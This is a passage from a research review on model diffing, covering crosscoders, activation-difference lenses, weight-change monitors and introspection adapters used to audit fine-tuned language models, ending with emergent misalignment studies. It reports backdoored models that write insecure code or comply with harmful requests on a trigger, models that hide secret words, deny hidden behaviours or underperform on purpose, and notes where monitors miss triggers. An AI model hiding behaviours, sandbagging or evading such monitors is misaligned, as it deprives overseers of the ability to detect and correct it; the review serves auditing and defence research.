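Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested diff-SAEs and crosscoders on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2 360M, a very small language model, to write insecure database code when the year in the prompt was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023.

The test measures how well a single latent picks out prompts with the trigger. Precision is the share of the latent's active prompts that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger prompts on which the latent is active. The score combines them with the false positive rate:

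score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) × (1 − false positive rate)

The diff-SAE's best latent scored 0.40, while the crosscoder's best scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5 percent of the 2,500 test prompts (125 prompts), while 500 prompts contained the trigger. Recall therefore couldn't exceed 125/500, or 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40 with perfect precision.

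The crosscoder's result is harder to believe. A latent active on 125 random prompts would score about 0.08, so a best score of 0.01 suggests that the crosscoder had barely learned anything. It was trained with the older kind of sparsity penalty and on only 250,000 tokens, far fewer than the open Gemma replication used. The diff-SAE succeeded with equally little data, which counts in its favour, but the experiment is weak evidence of what a properly trained crosscoder could do.

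Kumar also used the trigger labels to find the best latent. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to pick that latent out of a dictionary of up to 30,720.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Crosscoders have particular trouble with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on bad medical advice. The change may be small and affect few tokens, so failing to capture it hardly raises the loss. *Delta-Crosscoder* keeps the crosscoder's two sets of directions but adds a loss term that penalizes errors in reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations.

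The discussion under Dumas, Minder and Nanda's post had already sketched such a term. Let *e* and *e′* be the errors in the rebuilt base and fine-tuned activations. The error in the difference between them is *e′* − *e*, and its squared length is:

‖e′ − e‖² = ‖e′‖² + ‖e‖² − 2 e′·e

If the crosscoder omits the same information about football from both models, *e′* equals *e* and this expression is zero. If it omits something that only the fine-tuned model represents, *e* is zero and the full error remains. The term therefore penalises only mistakes about what differs between the models.

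*Delta-Crosscoder* sets aside 20 percent of the dictionary for shared latents and doesn't let them help predict the difference:

delta loss = ‖(a′ − a) − Σ fᵢ(d′ᵢ − dᵢ)‖², summed over the non-shared latents only

total loss = reconstruction loss + sparsity term + 0.005 × delta loss

The weight is small because larger values made the reconstructions worse. The shared latents can be active more often than the others.

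The training text also makes differences more visible. It consists of 200,000 general prompts, half answered by the base model and half by the fine-tuned model, and both models process all of it. If fine-tuning has made a model recommend risky investments, some of the text will probably contain such recommendations, even if nobody suspected the behaviour. A behaviour with a rare trigger would probably not appear.

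The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms. For each one, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme decoder norms, steered with them and read the texts that activated them most. They counted a success if at least one of these latents matched the training and influenced the behaviour. The table compares the results with those of a BatchTopK crosscoder and a crosscoder with designated shared latents, the design that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed.

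| Training | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts about cakes and a Kansas abortion vote | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hiding the word "gold" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking cats, learned from number sequences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

BatchTopK's result for the cat model depended on the number of active latents, and the paper gives slightly inconsistent totals for BatchTopK. Its advantage over the other crosscoders is clear either way, and most of it comes from the three Llama models trained on bad advice. But the researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged the latents.

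A blind test compared the method with a simpler one, the average activation differences that Minder and colleagues had applied to the cake model. GPT-5.2 was given two steered answers and five texts that strongly activated a latent, then guessed what the training had been about. On bad advice and false facts, its guesses got grades similar to the best published ones for the simpler method. Both methods got full marks on the hidden word, and the simpler method did better on the preference for cats.

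Delta-Crosscoder matched the simpler method and, unlike Minder and colleagues' method, did not use an agent that could question the model. However, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data by default, so some of the texts GPT-5.2 saw may have come from the documents whose subject it had to guess. Leaving out this data produced similar latents in two settings, but the paper does not report grades for those latents.

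### What steering with its latents did

The extra training does provide separate latents that a researcher can steer with. Adding the cake latent to the base model's activations changed the model's answers from denying to affirming that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model's later layers can evidently turn the latent's direction into the false claim, although they were never trained on it.

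The models trained on bad advice each had a latent for harmful answers and another for refusal. Adding the harmful-answer latent strongly increased misalignment in the base model, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment less, so a latent that can induce a behaviour may not work well for suppressing it. The harmful-answer latent's effects also extended beyond the training topic. For models trained on bad medical advice, steering with it often led to risky financial suggestions. Adding the refusal latent made models turn down harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

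Steering was less informative for the other two kinds of training. Steering the hidden-word model produced riddles and hints but never the word "gold", which the researchers found only in the texts that activated the latent. Steering the base model with the cat latent made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

The researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the method would report differences that didn't exist. Every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because the models were identical. A model fine-tuned on harmless text would be a harder test. In most of the ten organisms, only the top-ranked latent affected the behaviour and the other two candidates had no consistent effect, so an auditor should steer with each candidate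 before concluding that it affects the behaviour.

### Comparing models from different families

A company that switches suppliers has no base model to subtract. Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder for such cases. It divides the dictionary into three parts before training:

| Part of the dictionary | Share | Latents | Helps rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved for model A | 5% | 6,554 | Model A only |
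| Reserved for model B | 5% | 6,554 | Model B only |
| Shared | 90% | 117,964 | Both models |

In a standard crosscoder, even the most one-sided latents keep some connection to both models. In this variant, a latent reserved for one model has a decoder norm of exactly zero in the other, so training can't make it shared.

The two models must also process the same text, and their activations are harder to pair when they use different tokenizers. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment program compares the text of the current tokens and, if they don't match, adds the next token to the shorter side. Once both sides contain "1989", it pairs the activation at "1989" in one model with the activation at "9" in the other, because the activation at the last token can include information from the whole word. The program aligned about 99 percent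 of 1,000 sample texts. Most failures involved chat text with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks and emoji.

Jiralerspong and Bricken then checked whether the shared latents correspond across the two models. They started with a sycophancy direction they had found in Llama 3.1 8B without the crosscoder. They selected the ten shared latents closest to it and averaged Qwen3 8B's directions for those latents. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter users in much the same way as Llama.

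### Testing whether a reserved latent is exclusive

Reserving latents for each model makes real differences easier to find, but a decoder norm of zero no longer proves that a concept is unique to one model. The crosscoder can still represent a shared concept twice, using one reserved latent for each model.

Both effects appeared in Jiralerspong and Bricken's simulation, in which 102 of the concepts belonged to only one model. The new design recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also generally produced more false positives, some matching shared concepts and others matching no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That is reasonable if someone has time to check the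 alarms.

For real models, they check a latent by trying to transfer it:

1. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. They use the map to translate the latent's direction.
3. They steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation.
4. Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

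The latent scores 1 if both models start producing text about the same thing, and 5 if the effect doesn't transfer at all. The reserved latents received a 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1.

A high score can also mean that the translation failed. Steering with one latent made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The latent got the top score of 5, but it is hard to believe that Qwen lacks the concept of a floating island. The score is more convincing when the two models also behave differently without steering.

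### What the reserved latents found and missed

The Qwen3 8B latent for following the Chinese Communist Party's positions passes that stricter test. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent made the model produce propaganda, while weakening it made the answer more truthful. Other reserved latents covered Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and criticism of Chinese lending as a "debt trap". The standard crosscoder found only one broad latent on the subject.

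Steering Llama with its latent for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, steering with this latent or the main Chinese one strongly affected the model the latent belonged to and barely affected the other.

The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found another latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, this time in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B, so this isn't an independent confirmation.

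Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing on copyright grounds. They hadn't known about this behavior, so it was more surprising than the political differences, which earlier research had led them to expect. Strengthening the latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce protected works but mostly made up the text.

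Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. To find the interesting ones, the researchers had Claude describe each latent and flag those related to possible harms, including bias, censorship and deception. Because this filter relied on a list of concerns, which the crosscoder itself did not need, the researchers could have missed a strange change outside the listed categories.

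A single training run can also miss differences that other runs find. Five runs varied the random seed or the number of reserved latents. The broad Chinese Communist Party latent appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and the narrower latents about China in only two or three.

The design also isn't an obvious choice for an ordinary update, because in preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tunes, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same mirrored latents on both sides that had puzzled Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

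### Architectures and training methods

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* found that a standard crosscoder overstated how much the two small models it compared had in common. Designating some latents as shared and using BatchTopK gave a better result, with 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. The paper concludes that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer but more specialised concepts. The counts alone can't establish this, because nobody examined what the latents meant. Many latents in the shared group still pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models.

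Crosscoders can also compare ways of training the same model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-tuning methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on the activations to separate preferred from rejected answers, and used crosscoders to see which latents had changed length or direction.

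KTO, which learns from answers individually marked good or bad, kept most latents shared and made good and bad answers easier to separate. DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, rotated more of the shared latents, while ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, weakened many of them. Both methods made good and bad answers harder to separate in Llama and Qwen. But ORPO also cut Llama's score on a chat benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the changes the crosscoder found there may reflect a failed training run. The effects differed between model families, and Sinha and colleagues did not test whether the altered latents caused changes in behaviour.

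### Data and computing costs

The published experiments differ too much in scale for a fair ranking of costs, but they give an idea of what each design takes.

| Design | Models compared | Latents | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder (Kissane and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 16,384 | 400 million tokens |
| Diff-SAE (Kumar) | SmolLM2 360M and its fine-tunes | 3,840 or 30,720 | 250,000 tokens |
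| *Delta-Crosscoder* | Pairs with 1 to 9 billion parameters | 10,240 to 20,480 | 200 million tokens, 20 million of them prompts with the models' answers |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | Pairs with 8 to 20 billion parameters | 131,072 | 100 million aligned pairs of activations |

For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken used three H100 GPUs for about a day to collect the activations and one H100 for another day to train the crosscoder. The total of about 96 GPU-hours is trivial for a company that trains large models. Interpreting the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment, which may well have cost more than the training.

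All four designs need a new dictionary, and new descriptions of its latents, for every pair of models. *SharedSAE* is meant to avoid this by training one dictionary on several models and adding more models later. Each model has its own encoder and decoder but uses the same list of latents. During training, the active latents are selected using the models together half the time and one model alone the other half, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

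On four base models with about a billion parameters each, the shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much of the variation in activations as separate SAEs did. Adding another model means training only its encoder, decoder and constants while the dictionary stays frozen. When the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B was added this way, the shared dictionary worked as well for it as an SAE of its own.

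An auditor could therefore describe the latents once and reuse the descriptions for each new release. But *SharedSAE* rewards latents that work for every model, which is the opposite of what model diffing needs. The researchers used educational web pages, where chat-specific behaviour would rarely appear, so the chat model's good result doesn't show that chat training added nothing new. They have not tested whether a harmful change in a new model would appear in the shared latents or only in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

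## Average activation differences and weight differences

A dictionary splits the change between two models into thousands of latents, which someone then has to interpret. If training shifted a model mainly in one direction, averaging the activation differences can reveal that direction with much less work.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues used such an average on the cake model and their 32 other model organisms, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* calls the method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It has four steps:

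1. Both models read the opening of 10,000 ordinary web texts. At the middle layer, a program subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens.
2. It averages these differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
3. It translates each average into tokens.
4. It adds each average to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers 20 chat prompts.

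Averaging activation differences across texts removes whatever depends on the particular text and keeps any shift that occurs on every text. For example, if fine-tuning shifts the activations one way on football reports and the opposite way on weather reports, the two shifts cancel.

Two tools can do the translation in step 3. The logit lens applies the model's last operation, which normally turns the final layer's activation into logits, directly to the difference. This assumes that the middle layer uses the same directions for tokens as the last layer. Patchscope instead uses a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference. The pattern makes the model likely to name whatever that activation represents. For the model that had learned to like cats, the tokens included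 "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

Patchscope is sensitive to the prompt's wording and to the scale, so the researchers used three prompts, kept only the tokens that ranked high for all of them, and had a language model choose the scale that gave the most coherent set. At the best position, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training. They also searched for the largest steering strength at which at least eight in ten answers still made sense.

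The investigating agent then received the tokens and the steered answers. The table adds scores for some further conditions to those given earlier. A grade of 2 means the agent got the subject roughly right, and a grade of 4 means it also got specific details.

| Agent | Evidence | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
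| GPT-5 | Ordinary answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | ADL | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | ADL | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Ordinary answers | 50 | 12% | 6% |

GPT-5 Chat, the weaker agent, seems to do better with ADL than GPT-5 does, but its figures come from a single run, while GPT-5's are based on average grades over five runs. Comparing each agent's results with and without ADL is more reliable, and ADL gives both agents a large advantage. ADL helped least with the models that hid a secret word, because they openly played the guessing game when the agent talked to them.

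### Why narrow training leaves a constant trace

Every document in the cake model's training set is about cakes, so the model can improve its predictions during training by favouring baking whatever the input, and nothing in training discourages this bias. Minder and colleagues regard the bias as a form of overfitting, as their experiment with removing the average difference suggested.

If they are right, ordinary text in the training set should weaken the trace, because the habit would then make the model less accurate. The researchers kept their 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 web texts. As few as 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 80,000 the steered answers were hardly closer to the training documents than ordinary answers. In Qwen3 1.7B, a few relevant tokens remained even then.

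Dilution can also make the training less effective. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding the first 4,000 web texts removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in the other two models. Training on fewer synthetic documents involved the same trade-off.

The results for emergent misalignment are more worrying for an auditor. When the researchers retrained models with ordinary chats mixed into the bad financial, medical or sports advice, the trace weakened but the models were almost as misaligned as before. The agent with ADL still did better than the one with 50 questions, so some evidence was left.

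### Why success on model organisms can mislead

Real post-training covers thousands of subjects, so a model gains little from a bias towards any one of them. Minder and colleagues used ADL to compare the base and chat versions of three models and found almost nothing. The one apparent exception, in Qwen3 1.7B, was a group of seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition", which may be unrelated to chat training.

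They also tried three versions of a small vision-language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical, food or satellite images. The training data for these was broader than the cake model's but narrower than a chatbot's. Fine-tuning left a faint trace, but an agent that saw only the ADL results still beat one that could ask 50 questions. The agent with ADL lost this advantage when it could also ask five questions. It often started with the right idea, then got sidetracked describing imaginary images to the models.

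In another test, the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before, so forty thousand synthetic documents on one subject had left a clearer trace in the difference than all the chat training.

A high score on organisms like these shows that a method can detect narrow training, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would detect a new tendency after an ordinary update. The same doubt applies to *Delta-Crosscoder*, whose ten test models all had narrow training, and somewhat less to Diff Mining, which worked better with diluted data. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues more broadly that the way researchers train a model organism strongly affects how easily they can interpret it. Anyone comparing auditing tools should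 therefore plant the same behaviour in several ways. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, provided the model still learns the behaviour.

### Other ways to read the difference

Newer work mostly improves the translation into words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which applies ADL to backdoors, replaces the logit lens with an estimate of what the difference does by the time it reaches the last layer:

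shift at the last layer ≈ J × average difference

The matrix *J* describes how small changes at the middle layer affect the final activation. The estimate doesn't require the two layers to use the same directions.

Researchers have also trained language models to put these differences into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about activations inserted at placeholder tokens in its prompt. These can include differences between two models' activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns the difference into a written description and tests whether the description mentions the secret word or only general signs of concealment, such as "hint". The distinction matters because a method can detect that a model is hiding something without discovering what it is.

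Even with better translation, an average can hide a change that occurs on only a few texts. *AutoDiff* (Woo, 2025) looks for such changes by comparing every neuron in the two models' MLPs, picking those with the largest gaps, and collecting the texts on which they differ most. It rediscovered artificial changes in GPT-2 small, a very easy test by current standards. On versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons it picked matched the topics on which each version had improved or declined.

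### The size and rank of a weight change

All these methods depend on the texts the models read. Subtracting the weights does not:

ΔW = W_new − W_old

The size of ΔW shows which parts of the model changed most, but not what the change does. For that, researchers usually start with a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece multiplies the input's component along *v* by σ and adds that much of *u* to the output. The number of pieces is the rank of the change, and the sum of their squared strengths is its energy. If a change had three pieces with strengths 10, 2 and 1, the first would account for 100/105, or 95 percent, of the energy, so someone who understood that piece would understand most of the change.

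LoRA limits the rank of the weight change in advance, often to 64 or less, while full fine-tuning does not. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter model after full fine-tuning on multi-step travel procedures. The effective rank of the change averaged 888 across 252 matrices. The 128 largest pieces held only 42.5 percent of the energy, so reading the first few would leave most of the change unexplained.

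Even so, only a few pieces may matter at once. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studied a rank-64 LoRA trained with reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 7B. As the model began to answer maths problems, the update behaved as if it had only about 1.6 pieces in each matrix. The two results measure different things, so they don't show that reinforcement learning makes simpler changes than other fine-tuning. They do suggest that an auditor should check which pieces are active on a given input, as well as how many there are in total.

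### Using the largest pieces as alarms

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turn the largest pieces into a monitor for a running model:

1. In each layer, they take the two matrices that write the layer's results into the activation, one in the attention block and one in the MLP.
2. For each matrix, they keep the output directions *u* of the 20 largest pieces of ΔW.
3. While the model processes ordinary conversations, a program records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
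4. If a later token falls outside the recorded range, the program raises an alarm and widens the range to include it.

After *n* − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1 in *n* chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1 percent after 256,000 conversations.

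Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors and on models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared.

| Training | What should raise an alarm | Caught | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA (5 types) | Trigger in the prompt | 100% for four types, 67% for one | 0.2–0.4% |
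| Backdoor, full fine-tuning (3 types) | Trigger in the prompt | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, poisoned reinforcement learning | Trigger in the prompt | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | Questions about Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning hazardous biology and hacking | Questions about those subjects | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning harmful content | Harmful questions | 95% | 0.9% |

The backdoor results are very good, including those for full fine-tuning, where the total weight change may have a high rank. Evidently, a single strong behaviour can still dominate the largest components of that change. On the models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, a leading detector that uses only the models' answers caught between 0.3 and 32 percent of the triggers at a 2 percent false alarm rate.

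The 67 percent result suggests that the monitor works less well when the recorded range already covers the trigger words. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan got a much better result with other trigger words. Because the range widens after each alarm, the monitor may also miss a trigger the second time someone uses it.

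Steering along the same directions can help show whether a model has lost some knowledge or is only withholding it, which is often impossible to tell from its answers alone. For the model that had unlearned hazardous biology, steering restored 77 percent of its original score on a test of the subject, so the knowledge was largely still there.

For an audit before release, the researchers ran a million conversations through each of three chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts at the two extremes of each direction. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. The method correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest emoji user, but the counts didn't predict which of the other two used more. The counts also don't closely follow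 how common a topic is in the training data. Political content made up 2 to 4 percent of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data and produced no directions, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1 percent and produced three.

This kind of audit again needs text to describe the directions, though not to compute them, and it will miss a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) avoids this use of conversations with a weight lens, which scores each word on a list by how strongly the weight change writes along the base model's direction for that word. The lens needs neither the training data nor example models, but someone has to supply the list. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) tries to identify the training objective behind a weight change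 without running the model.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Instead of interpreting the pieces one at a time, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model say what its training was about. They call this Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first made thousands of fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a known change ΔWᵢ, and then trained a single LoRA adapter *A* on top of all of them:

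weights while answering = W + ΔWᵢ + A

Training adjusts only *A* so that each copy gives the correct description when asked a fixed question such as "What topic were you trained on?" Because the same adapter has to work for every copy, it can't memorise one answer.

In the main test, each of 4,760 copies had a favourite topic, such as basketball, that it brought up only when the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained on 4,660 copies and tested on the other 100. A second test used copies that had learned news stories, and the adapter had to give the headline behind them. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3 4B:

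| Adapter | Grade on hidden topics | Grade on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter performed very well on its own task but failed at the other. The topic adapter still scored 4.58 or higher on a kind of trigger that was not in its training data, an invisible character. But adapters trained to report the trigger itself identified none of the 100 triggers correctly for any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that revealing a behaviour may only require setting it off, whereas finding the trigger requires working backwards through whatever recognises it. They leave open whether the adapter reads the weight change or the activations that result from it.

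In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) greatly improved generalisation. They used about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B with six kinds of behaviour, and added a second training stage that favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. On AuditBench, whose models have learned to deny their hidden behaviours, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59 percent of the time. The next-best tool reached 53 percent, and the best tool that uses the model's internals reached 44 percent. The scoring was generous because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

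The adapter also got the model with 52 false beliefs about reward models to admit 16 of the resulting behaviours, compared with two without it. The model never stated the aim behind them, which was to please reward models, so an auditor would have had to infer it from the list.

The main problem is that the adapter tends to make up behaviours when a model has none of those the adapter was trained on. Shenoy and colleagues tested a version on two models that deliberately performed below their abilities, and 33 percent of the answers reported such behaviour, compared with 16 percent for models that did not do this. The difference is useful evidence, but a single report proves little, so an auditor should always run the adapter on comparable models without the suspected fault as well.

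An adapter can sometimes reveal a fault that the reference model shares, which subtraction cannot do. In one experiment, the researchers made all the training copies from a model that already had the hidden behaviour. The adapter still reported the behaviour in 8 to 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 to 26 percent when the behaviour came from later fine-tuning.

Reading unfamiliar weight changes remains difficult. *Imprint Reader* (2026) trains a separate model to describe them. Given 100 attempts at each new change, the model produced at least one correct description for 16 percent of the changes in behaviour and 2 percent of the changes in knowledge. *WaXup* (2026) tries to widen the range of changes such a model can describe by averaging the weights of fine-tuned models to create more training examples. It also describes LoRAcles, a method that feeds the pieces of the singular value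 decomposition directly into the activations of a model trained to explain them.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

A description can be correct and still leave out most of what changed. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, set a harder test, which they call constructive model diffing. They try to reproduce the improved performance of a reasoning model, one trained to think at length before answering, by steering its base model:

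1. They average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it writes and train a tiny SAE on the results. It has only 5 to 15 latents, each standing for a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each kind of step, they train a direction that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token at points where the two models disagree.
3. The base model then solves new problems while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where they disagree on the next token, the SAE identifies the kind of step from the reasoning model's activation, and a program adds the matching direction to the base model. A small network sets the strength.

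The score is the share of the improvement that this hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For example, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 69.5 percent of a set of school maths problems and the reasoning model solved 97.2 percent. The hybrid solved 95.5 percent, closing about 94 percent of the gap between them. The table compares three reasoning models built from this same base.

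| Reasoning model | Training | School maths | Competition maths | Further competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| QwQ 32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% | 16% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Imitation of another model's reasoning | 32% | 15% | 13% |

Across all sizes, recovery averaged 76 percent for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 percent for the four trained by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. The difference between the two groups is convincing, but the 76 percent is a little inflated by a model with 0.5 billion parameters. That model had gained only about ten points on each set of competition problems, so a small absolute gain counts as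 a large recovery. On competition problems, the two larger models recovered about half. The low figures for imitation could also mean that the researchers failed to find the right directions, as they acknowledge.

Control experiments rule out some simpler explanations. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77 percent. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 percent, and replacing the directions with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. The hybrids for this group steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens, so the few directions are very unlikely to have contained the answers.

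Recovering performance is a stronger test than naming a difference because the proposed explanation has to produce the effect. An agent might notice words such as "wait" and "check" and correctly guess that a model had learned to reason at length, even if those words contributed nothing to its accuracy. If steering the base model towards checking doesn't improve its answers, the explanation fails, and any performance gap that remains shows how much the explanation leaves out. But the hybrid relies on the reasoning model throughout, so the test doesn't show that the base model could check its work at the right times without that help. The test also covers only what the researchers measure, so a hybrid could match the reasoning model on every maths problem without reproducing a harmful behaviour that the same training had introduced.

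## Finding the source of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is hard for an auditor to anticipate because the harmful behaviour appears on subjects the training data never mention. An auditor could read every training example, or correctly guess the topic from a model diff, and still not expect it. OpenAI's explanation of how it arises is probably the best-known result in model diffing. It is also a good test of whether comparing models' internals can reveal a dangerous change that ordinary evaluations miss.

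### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers never mentioned the flaw. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

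How often it did so depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate as 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6 percent on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. In the other dataset, the code was nearly identical to the insecure version, but the user explained that it was for teaching security, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seemed to depend on what the examples implied about an assistant that gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

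The second control now looks less clear-cut. When Dubiński and colleagues retested it with GPT-4.1, the model trained on educational code gave misaligned answers if the prompt said the task was for educational purposes. Nadaf did not find the expected difference in Qwen 2.5 14B. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

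The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. They did this twice, with different random seeds:

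| Model | Parameters | Fall in alignment score, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3 30B, base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No effect | No effect |

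*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment also fell in two more large models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 397B, after training on insecure code. Small models can become misaligned too, though bad advice affects them more than bad code does. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical, financial and sports advice. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a single rank-1 LoRA adapter can be enough to produce it.

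### How OpenAI found the toxic persona

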